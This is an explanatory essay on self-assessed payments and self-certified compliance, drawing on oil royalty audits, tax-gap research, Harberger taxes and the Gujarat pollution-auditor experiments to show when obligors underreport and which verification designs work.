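# When the party that owes also decides how much it owes: self-assessed payments and self-certified compliance

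## Who sets the bill, and how it can be checked

In self-assessment, the party that owes a payment also calculates how much it owes. Income tax is a familiar example. In the United States, taxpayers fill in their own returns, and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) accepts most of them as filed, according to the IRS's *Compliance presence*. Streaming services likewise calculate the royalties they owe songwriters, and film studios calculate the profits they have promised to share. In self-certification, a related arrangement, a party declares that it has met a standard, as when an AI company judges whether it has kept its own safety rules. In both, the obligor is the party that owes the payment or duty, and the beneficiary is the party with a claim to it.

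Oil and gas from US federal land and waters show the arrangement at full size. Companies hold almost 26,000 producing leases there, and their royalties brought in more than $14 billion in fiscal 2024, according to GAO's *Oil and Gas Royalties* (2025), a study by the Government Accountability Office, the audit agency of the US Congress. Each month a company works out its own royalty with this formula:

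royalty = (sales volume × unit price × royalty rate) − deductions

A company that sold 10,000 barrels at $70 under a lease with a 12.5% royalty would owe $87,500 before deductions. It may subtract reasonable transport and processing costs. It enters the figures in a government web portal and pays the Treasury the amount it calculated.

For six years, the company can also revise a report by entering a reason code, with no supporting documents. In GAO's example, a company reports transport costs of $2 a barrel, later finds paperwork for $3, and lowers its royalty. The Office of Natural Resources Revenue, which collects the money for the Interior Department, has seven years from the original due date to check the figures and claim any shortfall. The office aims to finish an audit in 18 months, so a revision at the end of year six leaves it too little time. Over fiscal years 2014 to 2024, revisions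 reduced royalties by a net $2.7 billion, or 2.8% of the $96 billion companies first reported.

Much of that may be correct, but nobody in government can say how much. The office's last estimate of the gap between what it collects and what it should collect was about $100 million, for 2010 and 2011. GAO tried to produce a newer figure for its report *Federal Oil and Gas Royalties* (2024), but the office's data were too poor to support one.

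### Five decisions inside one bill

"How much is owed" sounds like a single question, but somebody has to make five decisions before there is a number:

1. The rule: which rate or formula applies.
2. The base: what quantity the rate applies to, and what the obligor may take off it.
3. The classification: which category a transaction falls into, and so which rule governs it.
4. The measurement: how many barrels there were, and how much of the liquid was water.
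5. The power to change the rule later.

On federal leases, the government sets the royalty rule and can change it. The company calculates the amount on which the royalty is charged, classifies its own sales and reports the volumes, and the government may correct its work afterwards. The Senate Special Committee on Investigations' *Final Report and Legislative Recommendations* (1989) shows how much discretion those three tasks give companies under a similar system on Native American land. It drew on sworn answers from companies that paid more than 80% of the royalties there.

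The committee found that at least seven companies, which paid about a third of the royalties, had wrongly deducted the cost of moving oil or gas from the lease to a buyer from their royalty base. How companies classified their sales also mattered, because some sold to their own affiliates. A company that sells to itself has no reason to hold out for a high price, so federal rules required it to calculate royalties using at least the price paid for most oil or gas of similar quality in the same field. Companies that paid more than a quarter of the royalties testified that they did not apply this minimum even to in-house transfers.

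The most bitter dispute was over measurement. The buyer's employee, called a gauger, measures the depth of oil in the seller's tank before and after pumping, its temperature, and its share of sediment and water. Usually nobody from the seller's side is there. Committee investigators hid near eight remote leases and measured the oil again. At six of them, the buyer was Koch Oil and its figures were wrong in its own favour. Koch's own records showed a surplus of $31 million of oil over three years, while records from Sun, Phillips, Conoco and Kerr-McGee showed nothing comparable. The chairman, Charles Koch, confirmed a yearly surplus but denied under oath that the company was stealing, and called measurement "a very uncertain art". Oil & Gas Journal's *BLM Plans Tighter Regs; Koch Cleared* reports that the federal Bureau of Land Management and the tribal council of the Osage Nation later found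 no evidence that Koch had significantly underpaid. Honest errors should run in both directions, so the surplus is still some evidence against the company. But such disputes are hard to settle once the oil has gone.

The party that owes may make one, several or all of the five decisions. A salaried employee makes almost none of them, because the legislature sets the rate and the employer reports the pay. At the other extreme, a company may write its own safety rules, decide whether a product falls under them, run the tests and rewrite the rules the next year.

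### Why the obligor does the sums

Obligors assess their own payments because they already have the data. The company knows what it pumped, what it sold and what the pipeline charged, while the beneficiary would have to pay to find out. Inspecting each federal lease once a month would take more than 300,000 visits a year.

Congress has told the Office of Natural Resources Revenue not to audit when the cost would exceed the amount the office expects to collect. Compliance work brought in $600 million between 2012 and 2022, less than 1% of the $74 billion in royalties. *Improved Oversight Could Yield Millions More in Oil and Gas Royalties*, from Taxpayers for Common Sense, reports that the average audit recovered $466,628 and the average compliance review, a quicker and shallower check, recovered $115,746. Those are decent returns, but they don't include money that nobody looked for. A beneficiary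 who accepts self-assessment saves on administration but risks being underpaid.

### When hiding pays

How large that risk is depends on two quantities, the chance of discovery and the size of the fine. Suppose an obligor hides an amount x. The checker catches it with probability p, and it must then repay x plus a fine of f times x. If nobody catches it, it keeps x. If somebody does, it ends up f times x worse off than an honest obligor. Its expected gain is

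(1 − p)x − pfx = x[1 − p(1 + f)]

which is positive whenever p is below 1/(1 + f). The amount x drops out of the condition, so if hiding one dollar pays on average, hiding a million pays a million times as much.

| Fine on top of repayment (f) | Chance of being caught at which hiding stops paying |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 0.2 | 83% |
| 0.75 | 57% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 9 | 10% |

Two of these rows come from American tax law. The IRS's *Accuracy-related penalty* gives the penalty for negligence as 20% of the underpayment, and the IRS's *Avoiding Penalties and the Tax Gap* gives 75% for fraud. Actual audit rates are far below the thresholds. For 2021, the IRS examined 6.6% of returns reporting $10 million or more. With a one-in-ten chance of discovery and the fraud penalty, hiding $100,000 of tax owed yields $82,500 on average. To eliminate that gain at the same chance of discovery, the fine would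 have to be nine times the hidden sum.

In the top row, where the only remedy is repayment, an obligor that hides part of what it owes at worst breaks even. Conditions in the oil fields were close to this. Apache, an oil producer, analysed five of its wells and claimed about $100,000 from Koch for one year's shortfall. Koch paid promptly, and the Senate Special Committee on Investigations records no fine. The agency then collecting royalties had annual receipts above $4 billion, but since 1983 it had collected $74,000 in penalties on federal leases and none on Native American leases.

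The formula is a simplified version of a model that the economists Michael Allingham and Agnar Sandmo published in 1972. They treated a tax return as an investment decision. Reported income is the safe asset because the taxpayer knows exactly how much tax it will bear. Unreported income is the risky asset because it is untaxed if the authority misses it and charged at a penalty rate if the authority finds it. The taxpayer chooses the mix with the highest expected utility, meaning the average satisfaction from income across the two outcomes, with losses weighing more than equal gains.

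*An Evasive Topic*, Sandmo's later survey of the field, explains that some evasion is worthwhile whenever the tax rate exceeds p times the penalty rate. If the penalty rate is the tax rate times (1 + f), this is the same threshold as before. It applies even to cautious taxpayers, because the first hidden dollar adds almost no risk, but they hide less. In the same analysis, a higher chance of detection or a stiffer penalty reduces evasion. A higher tax rate can raise or lower it, because each hidden dollar saves more but the taxpayer is poorer and so less willing to gamble.

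Taken literally, the model predicts that nearly everyone cheats. With a penalty rate double the tax rate, anyone who sees less than a 50% chance of discovery should hide income, and Sandmo puts real audit frequencies well below 10%. His main explanation is that the chance of discovery can be much higher than the audit rate. Employers in most Western countries report wages directly to the tax authority, so the chance is practically 1 for most workers' pay. Many taxpayers also overestimate their chance of being audited. Some have a conscience, which Sandmo models as a burden that rises with the amount hidden and can keep a person honest even when evasion has a positive expected gain.

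Reputation has a similar effect. Several producers cancelled contracts with Koch after catching a gauger's false measurements, a loss that no fine schedule includes. Delay has the opposite effect. An obligor that repays six years late without interest has had a free loan, worth about $34,000 on $100,000 at 5% a year, so it can come out ahead even if it is caught. Discovery also doesn't always lead to conviction, as Sandmo points out. If only one discovered case in three ends in the 75% penalty, the effective f is 0.25 and the threshold rises from 57% to 80%.

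The largest omission, at least for companies, is disputes in which nobody hides anything. The Senate Special Committee on Investigations thought companies made most royalty payments in good faith and, when a rule was doubtful, read it their own way, as most taxpayers do. It estimated potential underpayment on Native American leases from 1978 to 1982 at $25 million to $60 million, or 4% to 10% of the roughly $600 million collected, and traced it mainly to valuation methods and deductions. In such cases p is the chance that the beneficiary notices the reading, contests it and wins. The IRS waives its negligence penalty for a taxpayer who had reasonable cause and acted in good faith, so an arguable reading can reduce f to zero.

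### Checking only the low reports

The deterrence model predicts whether the obligor will cheat under a given contract. In *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (1979), the economist Robert Townsend worked out which contract needs the least checking. In his model, two people sign a contract before either knows how a project will turn out. Afterwards only the one running the project sees the result, and the other can learn it only through a costly audit.

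Suppose the contract asked for 100 after a good year and 60 after a fair one, with no audit after either. The manager would report a fair year every time. So the payment must be one fixed sum for all unaudited results. An audited result must also cost the manager less than that fixed sum, audit fee included, or he would report an unaudited result instead. Townsend showed that, under certain assumptions, the best contract meeting both conditions requires an audit only when the result is below some cut-off. If the fixed sum is 100, the manager of a project that earns 150 or 300 pays 100 without an audit. If the project earns 60, he reports that he cannot pay 100, auditors check the books, and he pays less.

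This arrangement is an ordinary bond with a bankruptcy clause, or an insurance policy with a deductible, where small losses bring no claim and no inspector. The beneficiary gives up any share of the gains in a very good year. Promises to share gains cost more to check because the recipient needs to know the profits every year. Townsend remarks that publicly held shares accordingly require more verification than debt.

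Later in the same paper, Townsend weakens his own result by considering contracts that require an audit of a low report only some of the time. A manager who earned the high sum but reported the low one would lose everything if audited, so an audit probability somewhat short of certainty is enough to keep him honest, and each skipped audit saves its cost. As in the table above, heavier penalties allow less frequent audits. But Townsend's audits never err, and he notes that his model contains no independent auditors, so it cannot represent an auditor who depends on the obligor for the next contract.

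### Seven designs for checking

In these models, a check can raise p, raise f, or take one of the five decisions away from the obligor. Attempts to police self-assessment have mostly used some mix of seven designs.

- Third-party reporting means that someone other than the obligor, such as an employer or a bank, sends the same figures to the checker. It pushes p towards 1 for whatever it covers and does nothing for income that no third party sees.
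- Random audit with penalties is Townsend's cheaper scheme. It needs a fine large enough to make up for the audits that never happen.
- Auditors the obligor does not choose replace the auditee-pays model, in which the audited party hires and pays its own checker, as factories in the Indian state of Gujarat did with their pollution auditors.
- A base that is hard to manipulate leaves less to check. The going price in an oil field is harder to bend than the price a company charges its own affiliate, and Townsend's fixed sum cannot be bent at all. The fixed sum also ignores how well the obligor has done.
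- A collective with audit rights spreads the cost of expertise over many small claims. The tribes of the Wind River reservation in Wyoming bought a computer system to check 105 leases, and in 1986 alone it turned up about $300,000 in underpaid royalties. Tribes had gained the legal right to demand company data only when they began to tax extraction themselves.
- Open data let people with no contract and no audit right repeat the calculation, provided that the obligor publishes the raw quantities along with the total.
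- Enforcement by law or courts turns a discovered shortfall into a payment and a fine. The Bureau of Land Management's inspectors in Oklahoma had no police powers and were supposed to pass suspected oil thefts to bodies such as the FBI. They logged nine thefts in nine years, worth $20,490 in all, and reported almost none of them. One official told the Senate committee that he "didn't have the proper telephone number".

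## Income tax and self-declared property values

Measuring how much people and companies underpay when they assess their own payments requires recalculating what they owe in a representative sample of cases. The office that collects federal oil royalties has no recent estimate of this kind. Tax authorities estimate underpaid income tax by auditing randomly chosen returns and comparing the corrected figures with what the taxpayers reported. Income tax is therefore the best-measured case of self-assessment, though the measurements are less certain than they look.

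### The Danish audits

The cleanest evidence comes from Denmark. In *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011) analysed an experiment on a representative sample of more than 40,000 income tax filers. Tax officers thoroughly audited a random half of them and did not audit the other half. The following year, the authorities sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both halves.

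The audits found almost no evasion on income that an employer, a bank or another third party had also reported to the authorities, but substantial evasion on income that only the taxpayer reported. The two rates were 0.3% and 37% in a 2010 draft of the paper. Because third parties reported about 95% of all income, evasion came to only about 2% of income overall.

If Danes paid their tax purely out of honesty, they would have been about equally honest about both kinds of income. But the comparison is weakened because people were not randomly assigned to be employees or self-employed, and someone who wants to cheat may well choose a trade where cheating is easy. Auditors also miss things, such as wages that an employer pays in cash and never records.

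The second year of the experiment partly addresses this worry, because the authorities used a lottery that year. People who had been audited and people who received a letter declared more self-reported income than the comparison groups. Neither treatment changed the income that third parties reported. This fits the deterrence formula, because a letter raises the taxpayer's estimate of the chance of discovery, and for wages that chance was already near 1.

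Kleven and his co-authors also tested whether higher tax rates cause more evasion, a question the Allingham–Sandmo model leaves open. The Danish tax schedule has points where the rate on the next krone jumps, which gives people a reason to report an income just below the jump. The resulting cluster of reported incomes can come from hiding income or from legal planning, such as larger pension contributions. Audits remove only the part of the cluster that comes from hidden income. Higher rates increased evasion of self-reported income, but the effect was small compared with the effect on legal avoidance.

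### The American tax gap

The United States publishes a national estimate of its tax gap, the difference between the tax people owe and the tax they pay voluntarily and on time. The IRS's *Tax Gap Projections for Tax Year 2022* (2024) put it at $696 billion, or 15% of the tax owed. The agency expected to collect $90 billion of that later and never to collect the remaining $606 billion.

Not all of this is a self-assessment problem. About $94 billion was tax that people reported correctly but didn't pay on time, and $63 billion came from people who filed late or never. The remaining $539 billion was tax that people and companies understated on returns they filed on time. Individual income tax made up $381 billion of that, which the IRS breaks down by how much information it receives from someone other than the taxpayer.

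| What third parties do | Typical income | Share of income misreported, 2014–2016 | Tax lost, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report it and withhold the tax | Wages | 1% | $9 billion |
| Report it | Interest, dividends, pensions | 6% | $22 billion |
| Little or nothing | Sole proprietors, farms, rents | 55% | $179 billion |

The government lost another $71 billion on income that third parties report only in part, mainly partnership profits and capital gains. Errors in credits, deductions and similar items account for the rest.

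Under withholding, the employer deducts tax from each paycheck and sends it to the IRS, so a worker who wanted to hide wages would have to do it after the tax had already been taken. Most of the drop in misreporting comes before withholding, though. Misreporting falls from 55% in the bottom row to 6% in the middle row, and withholding lowers it to 1%.

Sole proprietors, meaning people who own a business that isn't a separate company, alone account for $117 billion of the loss. Some of the difference between them and employees comes from how profit is calculated. A proprietor pays tax on receipts minus costs. Suppose she takes in $100,000 and spends $60,000, for a true profit of $40,000. If she overstates her costs by 10%, her reported profit drops to $34,000, and she has misreported 15% of her income. An employee has hardly any costs to overstate. The proprietor also makes more of the five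 decisions from the last section, since she measures the base and classifies each expense as business or private, both without a witness.

### How solid the 55% is

Auditors found only part of the misreporting in the table. What they found for 2014 to 2016 implied individual underreporting of $145 billion a year, which the IRS raised to $278 billion, according to GAO's *Tax Gap* (2024). Because some examiners find more than others, statisticians estimate what the best examiner would have found on each kind of income and adjust everyone's results up to that level. For sole proprietors, the adjustment raised the estimate from $34 billion to $80 billion.

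IRS officials told GAO that they don't know whether their estimate is too high or too low. If every examiner overlooks the same kind of underreporting, the estimate will be too low. If some examiners wrongly treat honest entries as errors, the estimate will be too high because it applies their mistake to the whole country. In one pilot, IRS specialists in very wealthy taxpayers reviewed returns with more than $30 million of income alongside the examiners who normally do the random audits. The specialists generally identified different problems, which suggests that the usual examiners do share blind spots, at least on the highest-income returns.

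GAO's own analysis used only what examiners found. About 65% of sole proprietors had underreported their income, by $13,500 on average, while 28% had reported it correctly and 7.5% had reported too much. Even these unadjusted results lean strongly in the taxpayer's favour, as Koch Oil's measurements did in the company's. It is unclear how much of the underreporting is deliberate, because the IRS can't reliably tell lies from confusion, and American tax law causes a lot of confusion. GAO's *Tax Fraud* (2026) estimates the yearly loss from fraud alone at $116 billion to $304 billion, which is less than half of the gross tax gap even at the top of the range.

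The 2022 figures also rely on old audits. The IRS applied the compliance rates it had found for 2014 to 2016 to 2022 incomes, assuming they hadn't changed, so the resulting steady 85% isn't evidence that taxpayers behaved steadily. A new edition was due in autumn 2025 and hadn't come out a year later, according to EconoTimes' *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Update Leaves $606 Billion Estimate as Latest*. The agency's chief executive, Frank Bisignano, has questioned how useful the estimates are and is reviewing the method. Johnson, in *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts*, argues that the review is no reason to hold back the numbers, because without them nobody can judge how recent staffing changes have affected compliance. Johnson was in charge of data at the IRS when it produced the 2022 figures, so he has a stake in this, but his point seems right for any beneficiary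 that stops measuring its own losses.

### Two records that have to match

None of these doubts changes the ranking. American and Danish auditors used different methods, and both found that people accurately report what someone else has already reported to the tax authority.

When an employer pays a worker $50,000, it reports the amount to the IRS and gives the worker a copy of the report. The IRS compares the employer's figure with the worker's return. If the worker reports only $40,000, a computer can find the mismatch at almost no cost and without an auditor, and the worker knows this.

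Checking a worker's tax return against the employer's wage report fails if the two agree on the same false figure. For a $50,000 wage, they could both report $40,000, with the other $10,000 paid in cash, and split the tax they save. The employer has a reason to refuse, because wages reduce its taxable profit. At the US corporate rate of 21%, leaving $10,000 of wages off the books costs it $2,100 in extra tax. But the worker can save more than that in income and payroll taxes, so both may still gain from the deal.

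Kleven, Kreiner and Saez (2016), in *Why can modern governments tax so much?*, explain why large firms usually don't evade tax. A large firm needs accurate books to operate, and many employees see them. Any one of those employees can expose evasion, by accident or on purpose, so the risk rises with the size of the firm. As a rough illustration, if each employee independently has a 1% chance of revealing the evasion in a given year, the chance of exposure is about 5% for a firm of five, 63% for a firm of 100 and over 99% for a firm of 500. Kleven, Kreiner and Saez use the same argument to explain how tax revenue grows as a country develops, since development brings larger firms.

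Third-party reporting should therefore fail where the third party is small, keeps no books, or isn't independent of the taxpayer, and that is where the losses are. A plumber's customers are mostly households, which send nothing to the IRS and may get a discount for paying in cash. A partnership reports each partner's share of the profit, but the partners may decide what the report contains. For a long time nobody had to report trades in digital currencies. Congress changed that in 2021, after GAO had recommended more reporting.

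Profit that crosses a border is even harder to check. A company might earn $100 million in a country with a 25% tax rate and own a subsidiary in a country with a 5% rate. If the subsidiary holds the trademark and charges the parent $40 million a year to use it, that profit is taxed at the lower rate and the group saves $8 million. The two companies' books match exactly because one owner controls both. The field price provided a benchmark for oil companies' sales to their own affiliates, but a trademark that nobody else uses often has no outside price.

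The tax gap figures capture little of this. The IRS lacks the data to cover corporations, partnerships and foreign income properly, and GAO notes that the gap excludes legal avoidance by definition. If the $40 million fee is defensible, the company owes nothing more and adds nothing to the gap. Good compliance figures are therefore evidence that obligors followed the rules, but little evidence of how far they could choose which rules applied.

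### A tax that buyers enforce

No employer, bank or anyone else has a record of what a house that last sold in 1990 is worth today, and only the owner knows what it's worth to her. Governments usually send an assessor. An alternative that needs neither an assessor nor an auditor is to require the owner to declare a value, pay a yearly tax on it, and sell to anyone who offers that price.

Suppose a house is worth $400,000 to its owner, meaning that she would be just as happy with the money, and the tax is 5% a year. If she declares $400,000, she pays $20,000 a year. If she declares $300,000, she saves $5,000 a year in tax, but a buyer may take the house for $300,000, leaving her $100,000 worse off. If she declares $500,000, she is less likely to lose the house, but she pays an extra $5,000 a year.

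Her best choice depends on how likely a buyer is at each price. Let V be the value to her, P the price she declares, t the tax rate, and q the chance that someone buys at that price during the year. Her expected cost for the year is

tP + q(V − P)

With made-up but plausible chances of a sale, the numbers look like this:

| Declared price | Tax | Chance of a buyer | Average loss from a forced sale | Total cost |
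|---|---|---|---|---|
| $300,000 | $15,000 | 30% | $30,000 | $45,000 |
| $400,000 | $20,000 | 5% | $0 | $20,000 |
| $500,000 | $25,000 | 1% | −$1,000 (a gain) | $24,000 |

Honesty is cheapest here, but only because I, so to speak, chose the numbers to make it so.

The example works because the chance of a buyer at the true value, 5%, equals the tax rate. Near the true value, each extra dollar she declares costs her 5 cents in tax for certain and brings her an extra dollar with a 5% chance, so she has no reason to declare more or less. If buyers are rarer, the tax saving outweighs the risk and she declares too little, and if they are more common, she declares too much. As with the deterrence formula, whether cheating is profitable depends on how a probability compares with a rate that the authorities set.

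### From Athens to Taiwan

*Radical Markets*, a book by the law professor Eric Posner and the economist Glen Weyl, traces the idea of self-declared property values to the *antidosis* of ancient Athens. The city made its richest men pay for public services such as warships. A man assigned this duty could challenge a neighbour he thought was richer to take it over or swap estates. A neighbour who had understated his wealth stood to lose by the swap.

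Sun Yat-sen, the first president of the Republic of China, wanted landowners to declare what their land was worth, and the state to either tax it at that value or buy it for that price. The economist Arnold Harberger proposed a version in 1962 in which any member of the public could buy, so people often call the scheme a Harberger tax.

Posner and Weyl revived the self-assessed property tax with a larger aim. They see every owner as a small monopolist who can hold out for too high a price, which keeps property with its current owner even when someone else values it more. A tax on the declared price makes holding out expensive. In *Property Is Only Another Name for Monopoly* (2017), they suggest a rate of 5% to 10% a year for most assets.

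Taiwan tried Sun's version of self-assessment from 1954 to 1977. When the government took land for public use, the owner's declared value determined the compensation. In *Self-Assessment of Takings Compensation*, Chang (2012) analyzed the data and found that most landowners declared less than their land was worth, and that it was rational for them to do so.

Suppose a woman owns a $400,000 house in a place where only the state can buy property at its declared value, and it takes one property in a hundred each year regardless of the declaration. If she declares a value of P and the tax is 5%, her expected annual cost is 0.05P + 0.01(400,000 − P), or $4,000 plus 4% of P. Each dollar she leaves off the declaration saves her an expected four cents, so she declares as little as the rules allow. Her neighbours do the same, and the few whose land the state takes are paid less than it is worth. Chang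 later wrote on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy that his studies of Taiwan had shown systematic under-compensation.

Taiwan later had officials set the values, but this didn't solve the problem. Officials use one valuation method for both the property tax and the compensation, and the land economist Tzu-Chin Lin argues that their valuation practices make owners give up part of their property's value without any law requiring it.

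### Forced sales and absent buyers

Taiwan shows what happens when the threat of purchase is weak, though it isn't a fair test of Harberger's version, in which anyone may buy. There are reasons to expect a weak threat in an open market too. A buyer has to notice that a house is underpriced, inspect it, raise the money and move. If all that costs $20,000, an owner can fairly safely declare nearly $20,000 below the market price. People may also hesitate to evict a neighbour, and in a small town or an industry with three firms, the likely buyers can agree not to buy each other's property. As with collusion in wage reporting, such an agreement is hard to keep among hundreds of people.

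If the threat of a forced sale is strong, however, people will hate the scheme. In a short post about the paper, Posner mentions that one person he told about the idea reacted very negatively. For example, a widow might refuse to leave her home for less than $600,000, although its market price is $400,000. To be safe from a forced sale, she would have to pay tax on $600,000. At 5%, that is $10,000 a year more than the tax on the market price, and she would owe it because she is attached to the house. A richer buyer could also take the home of someone who declared a low value because she couldn't afford the tax on a higher one.

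The tax also discourages improvements. Suppose an owner spends $50,000 on a new kitchen that adds $60,000 to the value of her house. An honest declaration then costs her another $3,000 a year, and after four years the extra tax exceeds the $10,000 she gained. Posner and Weyl set the rate as a compromise between getting property to the people who value it most and leaving owners a reason to invest. They accept that owners will overstate their values somewhat, because the rate is below the chance of a sale.

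These objections are strongest for homes. Weyl and Zhang (2016), in *Ownership of the Means of Production*, apply the scheme to licences for publicly owned natural resources, where nobody loses a family home and the government can write the forced-sale rule into the licence from the start. An oil lease would be a natural candidate. The rule would give the government a price for the lease, at least if several companies wanted it, but the leaseholder would still self-report how many barrels it pumped.

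## Pollution audits in Gujarat

When no employer, bank or buyer keeps a second record, somebody has to take a second measurement. Usually the party that owes hires an auditor to do it, as with company accounts, credit ratings, food safety certificates and carbon credits. The best evidence on how much harm this auditee-pays model does comes from Gujarat, in western India, where a team of economists changed who chose and paid factories' auditors and sent other people to repeat the measurements.

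Gujarat has about 5% of India's population and 19% of its factory output, and three of the country's five most polluted rivers run through it. The Gujarat Pollution Control Board oversees about 20,000 plants. In 1996 the state's High Court, unhappy with how inspections were working, ordered each plant with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit by a firm that the plant hired and paid.

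In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) describe an audit system with strict formal rules. A qualified team of four had to sample each plant's air and water in three seasons. No team could audit more than 15 plants a year, and no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row. The board could decertify an auditor for false reports and cut off the water and electricity of a plant that did not file an audit report.

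A proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about $800. Plants reported paying $480 on average, and both auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as $200 to $300. At those prices, many auditors can't have been taking all the required samples. The state pollution control board thought the reports worthless and gave them only a cursory look. Industry then asked the High Court to scrap the audits because the board never followed them up, but the court refused.

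### What the researchers changed

The trial covered 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. About nine in ten were textile factories. A lottery assigned 233 of the plants to a reformed system for 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 in the old one.

In the reformed system, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, and plants had to accept them. Auditors received a flat $900 per plant, enough to cover the work and a small margin, from a central pool of money that the researchers had raised. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, typically ten days after the auditor's visit. Auditors knew that these back-checks might happen, but in 2009 their pay didn't depend on the results.

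In 2010, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. For each pollutant, the researchers subtracted the back-check reading from the auditor's reading and divided the difference by the standard deviation of the back-checks, a measure of how widely the readings vary. For example, the standard deviation for biochemical oxygen demand, which measures organic waste in water by the oxygen microbes use to consume it, was 203 milligrams per litre at plants whose waste water got no further treatment elsewhere. An auditor who reported 28 where the back-check found 191 would score −0.8. The researchers averaged the water scores and the air scores separately, then averaged the two results. The most accurate half of the auditors earned $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700, so average pay stayed at $900.

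### What the back-checks found

The lying was easiest to see in the figures for suspended particulate matter, the soot and dust in boiler smoke. The legal limit is 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors in the old system reported that 93% of plants met the limit, but the back-checks found that 59% exceeded it.

The auditors' readings also bunched just under the limit. The table gives the share of readings that fell between 75% and 100% of it.

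| Who took the reading | Plants in the old system | Plants in the reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor | 73% | 39% |
| Back-check team | 19% | 14% |

The auditors' readings bunched just below the limit, but the back-check readings did not. Managers who wanted to spend as little as possible on filters could have produced real bunching there, but the back-checks would then have found it too. The back-checks also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported. An auditor who only lowered bad results would have no reason to make a clean plant look dirtier, so it seems likely that many auditors took no reading and wrote down a plausible number.

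Across all pollutants, 56% of the back-check readings at old-system plants were within the legal limits. Auditors falsely reported another 29% of readings as compliant. The reform cut those false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80%, but didn't end them, as the 39% in the table shows.

The same audit firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as legal when it worked in the reformed system, which suggests that the system did not simply attract more honest auditors. Duflo and her co-authors could make this comparison because some firms worked in both systems at once, nine in 2009 and 15 in 2010.

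### The dirtiest plants cleaned up

About six months after the last audit, the researchers sent teams to measure pollution at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the reformed system. Water pollution was 0.30 standard deviations lower. The difference for air pollution was 0.05, which could easily be due to chance. For biochemical oxygen demand, 0.30 standard deviations is about 60 milligrams per litre. The average was 191 and the limit is 30, so a plant could cut that much and still be far over the limit. The share of readings within the limits rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could also be due to chance.

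Nearly all of the reduction came from the top fifth of the pollution range. Part of it is due to a few plants under the old system with extreme readings, and capping the highest 1% of readings shrinks the overall effect from 0.21 to 0.11. Duflo and colleagues argue that the extreme readings are real, because the same plants had records of violations and high readings for other pollutants.

The board's penalties explain why only the dirtiest plants reacted. When its inspectors found a plant polluting at less than 1.5 times the limit, the board threatened closure or cut off the power in fewer than 10% of cases. Above ten times the limit, it did so in more than 70%. An accurate report therefore put only very dirty plants at serious risk of these penalties. Those plants could also avoid filing a report, and about three in ten of all plants filed none in a given year, with or without the reform.

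The researchers estimated that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and that the cleaner air and water were worth $7,300. They call these figures far from definitive, partly because the costs leave out what plants spent on running their equipment.

### Twice as many inspections

At the same time, the team ran a second trial on the board's own inspections. It covered 960 plants, including the 473, and gave a random half of them extra visits by recently retired board staff. Their average rose from about two visits a year to four.

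The board cited these plants for more violations and threatened more of them with closure. Yet pollution fell by only about 0.1 standard deviations, statistically indistinguishable from no change. In their first account, a report to the trial's funder titled *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), the researchers suggested that several steps still separated an inspection from the threat of a sanction.

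Enforcement could involve many steps, as one plant's file shows. Inspectors visited on 5 September 2008. The board ordered the plant to close on 12 January 2009, and 16 days later the plant had installed new equipment. After two more visits, the board ordered it to close again in May, then lifted the order in late June once the plant had changed its production process. The board pursued this case, but according to the supplement to the final paper (2018), it let the matter drop on about 83% of the occasions when it could have acted.

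The explanation had changed by the final paper, *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018). It reports that extra visits raised compliance slightly, by 3.7 percentage points on a base of 61% according to the supplement, and attributes the weak effect to poor targeting. When the board chose which plants to visit, it went to half of them less than once a year and to those it expected to be dirtiest as often as ten times. The extra visits went to plants at random. They turned up many more plants slightly over the limit, but no more at five or ten times the limit, because the board was already visiting those.

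The same deterrence formula that applies to taxpayers explains the result. A plant that gets a warning letter keeps what it saved by leaving its filters off, so a higher chance of discovery hardly changes its incentive to run them. Microeconomic Insights' *More Precise Regulation can Lower Pollution in India*, the researchers' own summary for a general audience, gives the example of an average plant, which would escape a penalty even if inspectors came every day. Random checks work on Danish taxpayers because an auditor who finds unreported income makes them pay tax on it, however small the sum. The Gujarat team also sent plants letters that reminded them of the emission limits without threatening an audit, and these had no significant effect.

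The researchers estimate that inspections the board targets itself cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. That figure comes from a model that assumes the board chooses its targets to cut pollution as much as possible, so it is less reliable than the trial's results. It does have some direct support, because after the trial the board's inspectors went more often to plants the researchers had found to be dirty, even though the researchers never gave the board those readings.

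Honest audits and extra inspections differed little in their measured effects on pollution, so the results don't establish that only the audits work. The plausible range for the audit reform's effect is about 0.02 to 0.4 standard deviations, which includes the 0.1 found for inspections. In the supplement, the reform's effect on compliance is 2.9 points, slightly less than that of the inspections. The trials leave little doubt that the reform made auditors more truthful, but the evidence that it made factories cleaner, though good, is much weaker.

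### Which part did the work

The researchers introduced the reform as a package because they had too few plants to test each part separately. They expected each part to fail on its own. A plant that can choose its auditor will look for a lenient one, whoever pays the fee. An auditor whom nobody checks can take a higher fee and still invent readings. The fee increase also didn't cover the extra cost of an honest audit on average, since the new rate was about $420 above the old price and the extra travel, sampling and laboratory work cost about $520.

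There are hints that the bonus and the back-checks both mattered. When the bonus began in 2010, reported pollution at plants in the reformed system rose 0.26 standard deviations above its earlier trend, while reported pollution at the other plants stayed flat. That looks like the effect of the bonus, but anything else that changed for the reformed group at the start of 2010 could have produced the same pattern. Audit firms that had recently been back-checked also reported more accurately at old-system plants, where they didn't expect back-checks.

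Two years is also a short test. Given longer, the back-check teams and the auditors might have begun to collude, as the researchers acknowledge.

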